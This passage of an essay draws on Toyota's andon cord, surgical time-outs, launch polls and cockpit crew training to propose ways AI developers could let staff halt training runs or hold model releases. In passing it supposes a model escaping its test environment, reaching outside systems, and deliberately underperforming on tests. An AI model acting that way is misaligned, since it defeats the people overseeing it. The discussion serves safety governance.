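By 1986, with largely the same workforce and comparable equipment, NUMMI was almost twice as productive as the old plant had been in its best years. It was 40% more productive than the average plant of the three big American carmakers, and its quality was the highest in the industry. Absenteeism fell to around 3%, and workers filed only about 30 grievances in the first four years.

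The cord alone cannot explain the plant's success, because Toyota changed nearly everything else at the same time. The plant built a Toyota-designed car to a stable schedule, and workers helped write the standard method for each job. Management promised to cut its own bonuses before laying anyone off. Employees also worked harder. GM's engineers had designed jobs to fill about 45 seconds of every minute, while the norm at NUMMI was closer to 57. Labor Notes, a publication for union activists, calls most of the success story a myth and argues that managers mainly learned from Toyota's system how to divide jobs into more repetitive and less skilled pieces. Adler is more favourable, though he cautions that a single case can neither prove nor disprove a theory.

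NUMMI counts against the fear that resentful staff are bound to abuse the power to stop. If they were, this workforce should have done so, but it did not stop the line often enough to keep the plant from outperforming its American rivals.

Workers' power to stop the line was less secure than the official account implies, because a superior could restart it without looking at the fault. Bob Silva, a team leader from the union's opposition caucus, told Adler that group leaders had begun to rush over and pull the cord again, sometimes without staying to find out what was wrong. He suspected that managers higher up were counting each group's downtime. Adler's later interviews suggested that the problem was temporary, but he still mentioned in his 1996 paper that group leaders sometimes did this under pressure to produce.

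### Why GM struggled to copy it

GM then tried to spread the system to other plants, starting with Van Nuys, also in California. Lean Blog (2010) reports that the attempt failed. Larry Spiegel, a manager who moved there from NUMMI, found that too many people were convinced they didn't need to change. They had been given less reason to change than the workers at Fremont, where everybody had already lost a job once and everyone who supervised others, down to the team leaders, spent at least two weeks working beside a counterpart in Japan. The Van Nuys workforce got no such trips and was sceptical from the start, according to a radio documentary quoted in Lean Blog (2015).

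Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, suggest a more general explanation, that GM's habit of treating its workers as interchangeable may have been one of the obstacles. In a passage that Roberto (2014) quotes, they point out how hard it is to specify exactly when a worker should pull the cord. Stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit, so managers had to trust the workers' judgement and motives. The workers would pull the cord only if they trusted management's response. A company can't create this mutual trust just by installing a cord.

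Shook saw what happens without it at another American carmaker's plant near Detroit in 1995. A worker fitted the wrong part and realised his mistake after the car had moved on. He had no cord to pull and no team leader nearby. A red button about thirty paces away would have shut down the entire line immediately, but he didn't press it. Formally, he had more power than anyone on a Toyota line, because nobody could delay or cancel the stop. But pressing the button would have halted all work and brought a supervisor over, and he had no reason to expect the supervisor to be friendly.

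Ford installed cords at a new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, where workers pulled them about twice a week in 2007. Ford had also created team leaders to answer the calls. Liker told Lean Blog that the finance department then announced it would compare Dearborn with a sister plant that had no such leaders, and might abolish the role if the leaders did not prove their worth. Liker believes the approach would have worked with more time, though he says he cannot prove it. The value of such leaders is hard to show because people who wait for calls look idle in the accounts, which do not record the faults they prevent.

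### Amazon's cord

Amazon adapted the cord for customer service. Onetto, who ran its operations from 2006, proposed the idea, and the company introduced it in about six months, as he describes in McKinsey Quarterly's *When Toyota met e-commerce*. When a customer complains of a defect, the service agent's computer shows whether another customer has already reported the same one. If so, the agent may suspend sales of the product without asking management. Shoppers see a notice on the website that the item is under inspection, and a quality team looks for the cause.

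In the first case, a customer ordered headphones and received a hard disk. The supplier had switched the barcode labels on two similar boxes, so Amazon's scanners registered the wrong product as correct. Confirming this with the supplier and relabeling the stock took a week. Onetto personally reviewed every case still open after two weeks, so someone senior had a reason to notice when a stop dragged on.

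Onetto says that 98% of the pulls were for a real defect. He is a company executive describing his own programme, but even a somewhat lower figure would be impressive for junior staff acting alone. Much of that accuracy comes from the rule that agents wait for a second complaint, which filters out most customers who broke the product themselves. The manufacturing consultant Michel Baudin (2014), in *When Toyota met e-commerce*, calls the cord a "far-fetched metaphor" because a Toyota worker pulls it on first noticing anything wrong, without waiting for complaints to accumulate.

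Baudin is right about the difference, and it matters for AI because waiting for a second report makes false stops rarer but lets the first fault through. Amazon can accept that when the fault is a wrongly labelled box, but if a model gets out of its test environment, the first occurrence may do the damage. The 98% figure also leaves out defects for which no agent pulled the cord, so we can't tell from it how many the system missed.

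### Which parts of the analogy hold for AI

The cord suits a car line partly because faults there are visible and frequent, a second person can confirm them quickly, and each stop is short. Training a model meets these conditions only in part.

A Toyota worker can see a fault because the company has defined normal work. Laura did not have to show that the seatbelt would have injured someone, only that it was not fitted as it should be. AI developers can define some things this clearly. For example, a closed environment should send nothing outside, and runs meant to be separate should not exchange messages.

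It is much harder to define what a model's internals should look like halfway through training. A model that deliberately does badly on a test may look the same as one that cannot do the task. Even NUMMI had trouble extending its standards beyond the assembly line. Maintenance workers asked how anyone could standardise their job when they never knew what would happen next, and AI research is less predictable than repairing a press. The cord is therefore best suited to the boundaries around a model, and rather poorly suited to what the model is learning.

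With 100 pulls a day, workers and team leaders get constant practice, and managers can learn from the numbers. Convis tracked quality by the gradual fall in pulls and stoppage time. Serious hazards in AI training are far rarer, so an engineer's first real halt may also be the first time anyone on the shift has used the procedure. Developers could compensate with drills, or by asking staff to stop for smaller irregularities too, though that would lead to more false stops. They should also be careful about being reassured by a year with few stops. Ford's Dearborn plant had only two pulls a week, but it is unlikely to have had a thousand times fewer problems than Georgetown.

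The comparison is weakest when it comes to confirming a problem. A team leader can look at a seatbelt and know within seconds whether something is wrong. An engineer might trace a strange network request to a badly configured server in a few minutes, but OpenAI took about two months to grasp the significance of what its staff had seen in May. Onetto considered ordinary software a hard case for the same reason. In his experience, programmers could not detect defects in real time, and customers ended up finding them.

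Toyota's delay before a stop is risky to copy in AI development because confirming a problem is slow. A car with a loose fitting gets no more dangerous in the minute before the line stops, but an agent that has found a way onto the internet can keep acting while engineers confirm the problem. If a program is scoring a model's answers wrongly, the run can usually continue to the next checkpoint, which is the closest thing in training to Toyota's fixed stopping position. If the model may be reaching systems outside its environment, the engineer should halt the run before looking for the cause.

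A short halt need not cost an AI developer more than it costs a carmaker. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. An hour's halt then wastes $200,000, as much as twenty minutes of a stopped line at $10,000 a minute. But nobody can promise that the halt will last only an hour. Toyota's stops are short because someone who knows the job is a few steps away, and Liker and Meier advise companies not to give workers a cord until they have such people in place. Lean Blog describes a hospital that gave its staff the authority first and sent their "stop the line" calls to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. An engineer who halts a run at three in the morning needs a colleague who is awake and understands the training environment, and the developer has to pay for that person every night, whether or not anyone halts a run.

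Toyota also limits the disruption from a stop by confining it to one segment of the line. AI developers can do the same by halting one run and keeping the others going, but only if the runs are separate. OpenAI's were not, so an engineer who halted one could have left the others continuing the same activity.

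## The surgical time-out: a fixed pause at which anyone may object

A surgical team pauses just before the first cut whether or not anybody is worried, unlike a worker on Toyota's line, who has to decide that something is wrong before pulling the cord. During this pause, called the time-out, everyone in the room confirms aloud that they have the right patient, the right part of the body and the right operation. The time-out is a hold point, so the operation doesn't begin until they have done so.

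### The time-out in American hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires a time-out as the last part of its Universal Protocol, a set of rules against operating on the wrong person or the wrong part of the body. Before the time-out, staff check the documents, test results and equipment against a standard list. A practitioner who will be present at the operation then marks the site on the patient's skin.

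Under the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force for hospitals since January 2026, a designated member of the team starts the time-out just before the incision. The surgeon, the anaesthesia staff, the circulating nurse and the operating room technician take part and must agree on the patient's identity, the site and the procedure. If a different surgeon takes over for a second procedure on the same patient, the team holds another time-out.

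The rules are less clear about what happens when someone objects. For outpatient surgery, the Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2025) specify that the procedure does not start until the team has resolved all questions or concerns. An earlier version of the protocol, which *Clinician* reproduced in *Mark the site and take time out before surgery begins*, called this "fail-safe" mode. But the sentence about resolving concerns is in the explanation, not the numbered requirements, and the new hospital rules do not contain it. A hospital team must still agree on the patient, the site and the procedure before it starts. If a nurse is worried about something else, such as a missing instrument, the effect depends on the hospital's own policy. The University of Toledo medical centre, for example, requires staff to correct any discrepancy found at the check-in before they move to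 the next step.

### The three pauses of the WHO checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) extended the idea to three pauses in its Surgical Safety Checklist. In the accompanying manual (WHO, 2009), a single checklist coordinator, often the circulating nurse, runs all three.

1. Before the anaesthetic, the coordinator confirms the patient's identity, the site, the procedure and consent, with the patient's help if possible. The anaesthetist confirms that the equipment works and answers questions about allergies, breathing problems and likely blood loss.
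2. Before the incision, all the people in the room give their names and roles. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse each confirm the patient, site and procedure. The surgeon then describes any critical or unusual steps, the anaesthetist raises concerns about the patient, and the nurse reports on sterility and equipment. The team also checks that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour and that any essential scans are on display.
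3. Before the patient leaves the room, the nurse confirms which operation the team performed, that no sponge, needle or instrument is missing, and that the specimens have the right labels. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

According to WHO's manual, the coordinator "can and should" keep the team from moving on until it has dealt with each step. WHO acknowledges that this may irritate colleagues and advises hospitals to choose the coordinator carefully. But if an essential scan is unavailable, the surgeon decides whether to operate without it, which in effect lets the surgeon override the coordinator. In an emergency, the team may also go ahead without a pulse oximeter, the device that measures oxygen in the blood, if its members agree that they have to.

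### How a pause differs from a cord

Objecting at a time-out takes less courage than pulling a cord, which interrupts people who think everything is fine. At a time-out the work has already stopped, and the nurse can object by answering a question someone has asked. The nurse may still struggle to find the words to contradict a surgeon. Airlines teach their crews how to word such objections.

Much of this advantage depends on how the coordinator asks. If the coordinator says "Any objections?" and carries on after two seconds of silence, a timid nurse has to interrupt, just as if there were no pause. If each person must answer individually, the operation can't start until everyone has spoken. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality similarly asks hospitals that adapt the checklist whether every person in the room will have an opportunity to speak before the incision, if only to introduce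 themselves. People who have spoken once may also find it easier to speak again.

A pause can only catch problems that somebody knows about at that moment. The team may agree on everything and discover ten minutes later that the patient is bleeding heavily. Adding pauses helps, since the final count should reveal a sponge left inside the patient, which a pause before the incision could not. Between pauses, the team still depends on someone speaking up unasked.

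Timing also affects how disruptive an objection is. A mistake found before the anaesthetic means a delay, but the same mistake found just before the incision may mean waking a patient who has taken the risk of an anaesthetic for nothing. The Joint Commission notes that some people want the time-out before the anaesthetic, partly so that the patient can take part, and it allows hospitals to hold one at both points.

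### Two studies with very different results

WHO tested its checklist at eight hospitals, in places as different as Seattle and rural Tanzania. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications became less common at all eight hospitals, although the change was statistically significant at only three.

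*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found almost no change in deaths or complications after hospitals introduced the checklist. The study compared about 109,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in a three-month period before the checklist with about 106,000 in a similar period afterwards, leaving out the months closest to its introduction. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. No single hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more.

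Ontario's figures are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they do not prove that checklists are useless. They do rule out an effect in Ontario as large as the near-halving of deaths in WHO's study.

Part of the disagreement may come from the studies' design. Both compared patients before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, with no control group, so other changes over the same period could have affected the results. Haynes and colleagues kept their study to less than a year to limit this problem. They also considered the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better because they know they are being watched. Having a researcher in the operating room did not explain the improvement, but staff presumably knew about the study even when nobody was observing them.

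The hospitals in the two studies also had different baseline rates. Haynes and colleagues found that deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The two studies therefore differ less on deaths than their headline figures do. They still differ widely on complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% at the same four hospitals. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers counted complications. WHO's study used trained data collectors who followed patients through their hospital stay, while the Ontario study relied on administrative records.

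How well the teams used the checklist may also matter. WHO's pilot hospitals volunteered, had a local leader, and began with one to four operating rooms each. In Ontario, 37 of the 101 hospitals adopted the checklist in the same month, April 2010, shortly before the province began requiring public reporting of its use. Almost all the large community hospitals later reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing his hands. WHO's manual had warned against rote recitation, and reported that resistance was greatest at pilot sites that tried to introduce the checklist everywhere at once.

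Poor use is a plausible explanation, but it could be used to excuse any disappointing result. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals had used a special programme or training to introduce the checklist. Urbach and colleagues got similar results over longer and shorter periods, but nobody measured how the pauses went.

A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015), had a better design. Researchers introduced the checklist to surgical units at two hospitals in random order, so units still waiting for it served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, the checklist probably reduces complications when teams use it properly, but its effect on deaths is less certain. Requiring hospitals to adopt it and counting completed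 forms may achieve very little.

### The pause or the antibiotics?

Even where the checklist worked, it is hard to tell which part was responsible. At the hospital with the biggest improvement in WHO's study, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly because infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Meanwhile, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%. Reminding staff about antibiotics probably helped those patients more than letting anyone object did.

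Staff at another of the eight hospitals, however, already performed nearly all of the six safety steps that the researchers measured. This barely changed, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps people talked to each other more or were more careful during the study. Haynes and colleagues thought that the improvement most likely had several causes.

### Nurses who could stop a doctor in Michigan

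In intensive-care units in Michigan, nurses followed a checklist while doctors inserted central venous catheters, and had explicit power to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. These catheters are tubes into a large vein and can carry bacteria into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes the programme, which aimed to prevent these infections. Doctors had to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, avoid the groin if possible and remove catheters that the patient no longer needed.

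Across 103 units, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) to zero within three months. The average had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 after about a year and a half.

This power is closer to a cord than to a time-out, because the nurse could use it at any point in the procedure. But the checklist already defined what justified a stop, much as Toyota's definition of normal work does, so the nurse only had to see that the doctor had skipped a step. An AI developer could similarly let a junior engineer block a training run from starting if nobody had tested the network restrictions.

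The nurse's power was only one part of the programme. Hospitals also gathered the supplies for an insertion on one cart, doctors and nurses discussed every day whether to remove catheters, and units received regular reports of their infection rates. The programme had no comparison group of outside units.

England then tried to repeat Michigan's success. *Matching Michigan* (Bion et al., 2013) followed a two-year programme that groups of intensive-care units joined at different times. The infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, but the fall did not speed up after staff were trained, and infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care also declined. Something else, perhaps earlier national campaigns, was probably reducing infections throughout English hospitals, and some of Michigan's improvement may have had similar causes. This does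 not show that the measures failed, because many units may have adopted them before joining the programme.

None of these studies, in surgery or intensive care, separates the effect of the power to stop from the effect of the checklist around it. An experiment could do so by giving every hospital the same checklist but letting nurses halt the work at only half of them. It should also count how often an objection changed what the team did. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to publish a similar number, because they consider the decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than a count of stops. Without such figures, the medical evidence supports a well-run pause with specific questions, but it doesn't show whether the right to object contributes a lot or hardly anything.

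### The launch poll

Rocket launches use a stricter version of the pause, in which a single "no-go" is enough to hold the rocket. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, nobody has to win the argument. The person running the poll calls each station by name, and the controller responsible for it answers. Controllers have limits written beforehand for things like pressure, temperature and weather, so a "no-go" often means only that a reading is outside its limit. A team can still call a hold after the poll, during the countdown, so it also has something like a stop-the-line cord.

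A poll collects objections only from the people it includes. On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching in the cold because they feared that the rubber seals would fail. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who made the final decision did not hear of the objection. Nobody polled the engineers the next morning. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

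Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that comparisons like the launch poll illustrate a principle but are not evidence that an arrangement will work at an AI developer. They are right to be careful, because a launch team knows in advance most of the readings that would mean a launch is unsafe, while people may disagree about which readings matter for a new AI model.

### A time-out before a model is released

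A hold point suits a model release better than a training run because a release happens at a definite moment. Shortly before launch, an AI developer could gather the people who know the model and ask each of them a question aloud, as in the following example.

| Who answers | Question | Answer that would hold the release |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer publishing the model | Is this the checkpoint we tested, with the same safeguards switched on? | Something has changed since the tests |
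| The head of evaluations | Have we finished every test we planned? | A result is missing |
| The head of security | Who will get access, and can we take it away again? | The access is wider than the company approved |
| Staff who monitored training and internal deployment | Have you seen any behaviour you can't explain? | Yes |
| The person on duty after launch | Can you shut the model down tonight without asking anyone? | No |
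| Everyone present | Do you have any other concern? | Yes, and nobody can resolve it |

The first question, whether the model being released is the one that was tested, is the equivalent of checking the patient's name. The two may differ because a developer may save many checkpoints and adjust the safeguards until the last day. A junior engineer can notice such a mismatch as easily as a vice-president. The question about unexplained behaviour is harder, because nearly every model does something odd, and the developer would need to decide beforehand how odd the behaviour must be to justify an objection.

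WHO recommends five to nine items for each pause and no more than a minute to go through them. A release can justify a longer meeting, but people should read the test reports beforehand. The company should also fix the questions and the required results before testing starts. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medical trials, in which researchers register in advance what will count as success so that nobody can change the pass mark to fit the result.

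One unresolved objection should hold the release. The person objecting would state the concern and, if possible, what would settle it, but would not have to prove that the model is dangerous. Many objections would disappear within minutes, once someone checked a setting or found a missing result. If the disagreement remained, the release would wait until the company had done more work or a senior executive had overridden the objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a written answer to the warning and a record that names whoever overrode it.

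This is weaker than the launch poll, because an executive could still insist on releasing the model. An absolute veto for every participant would be hard to defend when the concerns are matters of judgement, because one person with an unusual view of AI risk could block a product indefinitely. A release time-out would still be stronger than the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the model would be held back if a participant stayed silent or a question went unanswered, and an executive would have to override the hold openly.

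The person running the pause should not have a bonus that depends on the launch date. Junior staff should answer first, before hearing their managers say "go". Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep challengers' names out of the published record so that a junior person can say no without being penalized. Colleagues who heard the objection would still know who made it. A company could collect written answers before the meeting and have the coordinator read out the concerns without names, though in a small team everyone may guess who wrote them.

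The pause should also come before the company announces a launch date. Once customers have made plans and journalists have been invited, acting on an objection is much harder, as it is in surgery once the patient is asleep. The pause is especially valuable before a company publishes a model's weights, because it cannot take them back. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, so a developer also needs pauses before a large training run and before internal deployment. It should pause again before restarting a halted run, and require a written case that continuing is safe.

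These pauses might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. If someone had gathered its engineers in June and asked each one about traffic they could not explain, they might have told one another about the oddities they had noticed in May. The night-shift engineer would still need the power to make an initial halt.

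## Cockpit training: how junior crew learn to challenge a captain

Airlines began teaching junior crew how to contradict a captain after accidents in which somebody in the cockpit had noticed the danger and mentioned it, but had not persisted. The two best-known cases are the collision at Tenerife in 1977 and the crash of United Airlines flight 173 in 1978. In both, the junior crew raised the danger mostly by asking questions, which the captain answered wrongly or dismissed.

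### Tenerife: a question with a one-word answer

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, killing 583 people. Both had diverted there after a bomb exploded at their destination. Low cloud hid them from the control tower and from each other. The KLM aircraft stood at one end of the runway, ready to take off, while the Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing along it.

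The cockpit transcript in *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), shows that the KLM co-pilot did correct his captain once. He told the captain to wait because they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain said he knew that, and told him to ask for it. The controller gave them the route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The captain began the take-off while the co-pilot was still reading the route back, and this time the co-pilot did not object. He ended his message with "we're now at take-off", which the controller apparently took to mean that they were waiting in position.

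The controller told KLM to stand by just as the Pan Am crew reported that they were still on the runway, and the two transmissions interfered with each other. The next messages came through clearly, and in them the Pan Am crew said they would report when they had left the runway. The KLM flight engineer, whose job was to monitor the aircraft's systems, asked, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered with an emphatic yes. The two aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

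Spain's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) identified the captain's actions, including that emphatic answer, as the fundamental cause. In a passage the FAA quotes, the Spanish investigators suggested that his "great prestige" may have kept the other two from objecting further. McCreary, Pollard and colleagues (1998) also thought that his seniority may have intimidated them. This is a reasonable guess, but investigators couldn't ask the crew because everyone on the KLM aircraft died.

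The captain had other reasons to hurry. Visibility was getting worse, and new Dutch limits on working hours, which carried criminal penalties, might have forced him to interrupt the flight. McCreary and colleagues also discuss a theory that stress made him fall back on a habit from his more than ten years as an instructor. In simulator sessions, the instructor plays the controller and gives the take-off instruction himself.

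Whatever caused the captain's mistake, the flight engineer had the information to correct it and about fifteen seconds to do so. He asked a question, which the captain could dismiss with one word. "Stop, he's still on the runway" would have been much harder to dismiss, though the aircraft was already accelerating and might not have stopped in time.

### United 173: an hour of hints about fuel

The crew of United Airlines flight 173 had far longer. As they approached Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978, the landing gear dropped with a loud thump and the cockpit lights did not confirm that it had all locked. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The aircraft then ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb about six nautical miles from the airport. Ten of the 189 people on board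 died, including the flight engineer.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) lets readers follow the fuel supply almost minute by minute. The aircraft was burning about 220 pounds of fuel a minute. Shortly before 17:50, the first officer (the co-pilot) asked the flight engineer, and then the captain, how much was left. Both told him 5,000 pounds, enough for about 23 minutes.

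Soon afterwards the captain asked the engineer to work out their landing weight after "another fifteen minutes", assuming 3,000 or 4,000 pounds of fuel would remain. "Fifteen minutes?" the first officer asked. The engineer said there was not enough, and that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". He was right, since they would have had about 1,700 pounds left, enough for less than eight minutes of flying. But neither man pressed the point, and the engineer gave the captain a landing weight that assumed 3,000 pounds.

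The captain later sent the engineer to the cabin to check on the preparations. When he returned, the engineer told the captain they had about 3,000 pounds of fuel "and that's it". The captain said "Okay" and began talking about what to do with the fuel pumps if the gear collapsed on landing. An engine had stopped before the first officer said directly that they should land. Even after that, the captain had the engineer reset a circuit breaker to recheck the landing gear lights.

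The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain for not monitoring the fuel or responding properly to what his crew told him. It found that the other two crew members contributed because they either did not fully grasp how critical the fuel was or did not manage to convey their concern. The investigators did not settle which, and this matters because assertiveness training helps only people who have recognised the danger. Nobody on the flight appeared to have the specific task of watching the fuel.

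United's manual told crew members to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice, so that he "is aware of and understands the particular situation". The first officer and engineer therefore had a duty to speak, and in a sense they did. The Board thought a captain's stature and management style could make it hard for them to press the point. It also warned that a captain may take a first officer's silence as agreement and so become more confident in a bad decision. It recommended assertiveness training for all airline cockpit and cabin crew, and asked the FAA to have airlines teach captains the merits of a more participative style.

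### From a NASA study to a training course

The training that grew out of this work is called crew resource management, originally cockpit resource management. *Cockpit Resource Management* (Povenmire, 1989) traces the concept to a 1979 NASA study in which H. P. Ruffell Smith had crews fly complete trips in a simulator to study how pilots' workload affects their errors.

In a talk on the social psychology of the flight deck, Robert Helmreich, a psychologist at the University of Texas, drew on the study's results. Crews made more errors when one member had too much to do. In several cases, serious errors occurred when the captain took over the flying while also trying to make the important decisions. Helmreich argued that the captain is the last person a crew should overload, because stress narrows attention. He also noted that group members depend more on their leader under stress. Crews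 may therefore check their captains least when captains are most likely to need checking.

NASA and the airline industry held a workshop in 1979 on how crews could coordinate better and use all their resources (Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues, 1990). These include the knowledge of everyone on the crew, as well as instruments and people on the ground. United started a comprehensive training programme in 1981, and airlines and air forces elsewhere later adopted similar courses.

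The courses teach captains to brief the crew before the flight on the plan, the likely hazards and who will do what, and to ask them to speak up if they see something wrong. During the flight, one pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments and calls out any departure from the plan. They also check each other's important settings. On flight 173, the captain could have asked the engineer to tell him when the fuel fell to 7,000 pounds, and agreed that they would then start the approach even if the cabin was not ready.

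Captains also learn how to respond when someone speaks up. If a captain snaps at the first question, the first officer is less likely to ask a second, so training only the junior crew isn't enough. At an AI developer, the lead of a training run would also need to learn how to take a challenge. For example, the lead could say before the run starts, "If you see traffic you can't explain, wake me up. I won't mind if it turns out to be nothing."

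### Four steps from a question to action

Many courses teach graded assertiveness, which means raising a concern in steps, each more direct than the last. In one common version, the steps are probe, alert, challenge and take over. The junior person first asks a question, then states the danger, then says that the present course of action is unsafe and proposes another. If none of these works and the danger is immediate, the junior person takes over.

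On flight 173, the first officer mostly probed. The engineer reached the second step when he warned that fifteen minutes would leave them low on fuel. Neither challenged the captain until the engines began to fail. At ten to six the first officer could have said, "We have fuel for about twenty minutes. We need to start the approach now." The captain was preoccupied with the landing gear and could still have refused, but he would almost certainly have understood the warning.

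The night-shift engineer could use the same steps to raise the strange network requests with the lead of the training run:

1. **Probe.** The engineer calls the lead and asks, "Do you know why this run is sending requests to an outside address?" The lead says that it is probably a badly configured server and can wait until morning.
2. **Alert.** "I've checked the server settings and they haven't changed. The requests started an hour ago, and they're getting more frequent. If the model is making them, it has found a way out." The lead answers that the team is already behind schedule.
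3. **Challenge.** "I don't think it's safe to keep running. I want to pause now and restart from the last checkpoint once we know the cause. Is there anything that shows it isn't the model?" The lead has no evidence, but tells the engineer to leave the run alone.
4. **Take over.** "I'm pausing the run now, under the rule on unexplained outside traffic." The engineer pauses it, and then tells the lead and the security team.

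The engineer gives a fact at the second step and a specific proposal at the third, so the lead has more than unease to respond to. The engineer also asks what evidence would settle the question. If the lead can point to a known fault, the two may agree to continue after a minute's conversation.

The fourth step depends on the company having such a rule. Without one, the engineer would have to call the lead's manager and start again while the model kept sending requests. Even with a rule, going through all the steps takes time, so a flight engineer with fifteen seconds should skip the questions and call for a stop. The night-shift engineer should do the same if the model may already be reaching other systems.

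### The captain keeps command

Crew resource management lets junior crew raise concerns and take over in certain emergencies, but it does not give them a general veto. People often cite it as an argument for letting anybody stop the work, which is a much broader power. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft. If the captain wants to divert to Seattle and the first officer prefers Portland, the first officer can explain why, but the captain decides.

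A pilot may take control from the other pilot only in narrow cases, mainly when the other has become incapacitated. Under the two-challenge rule, a pilot who gets no proper response to two challenges assumes that the other pilot may be incapacitated and takes control. Incapacity can be hard to recognise. In simulator trials that Harper, Kidera and Cullen reported in 1971, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach, and in about a quarter of the trials the simulated aircraft hit the ground because the first officer did not take over. With a fixed number of challenges, the first officer does not have to judge whether a respected captain is unwell or just concentrating.

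A captain who answers firmly but wrongly is a harder case. The KLM captain responded to his flight engineer, so a rule triggered only by a missing reply would not have applied. Airlines can cover some of these cases by setting limits in advance, such as how far a plane may stray from its flight path near the ground, but they cannot do this for every disagreement about safety.

Many airlines give junior pilots something closer to stop-the-line authority during a landing. Either pilot may call for a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away), and the other is expected to comply at once. Even so, crews rarely abandon unstable approaches. Many airlines let only the captain decide to abandon a take-off, however, partly because braking from high speed can send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

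This difference suggests that a junior person's right to stop should depend partly on how dangerous stopping is. An aircraft in flight cannot pause, and two pilots struggling over the controls could cause the crash that both want to avoid. The main safety reason for giving one person command of an aircraft is much weaker for a training run, which can pause. It still applies somewhat to an AI system that customers rely on in safety-critical work.

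Hastings-Woodhouse proposes both an emergency pause and a dissent channel that would have to resolve concerns instead of just recording them. Cockpit training gives more support to the dissent channel.

Weakening the captain too much is also a risk. Helmreich mentions that junior members in several of Ruffell Smith's crews tried to usurp the captain's responsibilities. He thought an authoritarian captain, whom colleagues might dislike on an ordinary flight, could take charge very effectively in an emergency, while a more democratic one might find it harder. He expected the best crews in a crisis to have captains who cared about both getting the task done and how their colleagues were coping. An AI developer also needs somebody in charge after a halt, or several engineers may start changing the same system at once.

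### Does the training work?

Researchers usually evaluate this kind of training by asking whether participants liked it, whether their knowledge and attitudes changed, whether they behaved differently, and whether flying became safer. The evidence gets weaker towards the end of this list.

*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training. Participants generally liked the courses, and the studies mostly found improvements in learning and behaviour. The reviewers could not establish whether the training made flying safer. *Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?* (Salas, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed newer studies, including some from outside aviation. Participants again liked the training, but the results for learning and behaviour were more mixed.

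In their meta-analysis *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness*, O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008) found that the training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Few studies were good enough to include, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Changes in attitude are the least informative of these results. A first officer may agree on a questionnaire that junior crew should challenge the captain and still keep quiet on the next flight. Behaviour in a simulator is better evidence, because observers can record whether the first officer speaks up and what happens next. But pilots in a simulator know they are being assessed, often on skills they have just learned. A good performance shows that they can challenge a captain, but leaves some doubt about whether they will do it on a routine flight, when they have to fly with the same captain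 again.

Accidents are so rare that it is hard to detect whether the training reduces them. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and averages one serious accident per million flights. It would expect five accidents in ten years, or two and a half if the training halved the risk. Even if the training had no effect, the airline would have about a one in four chance of three or fewer accidents. Pooling many airlines would give larger numbers, but most adopted the training over the same years as better warning systems, simulators and aircraft. Some military and helicopter operators reported fewer accidents after introducing the training, but they were also changing other things. The training may still prevent accidents, but the fall in aviation deaths since the 1970s is not good evidence that it does.

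### The two-challenge rule in anaesthesia

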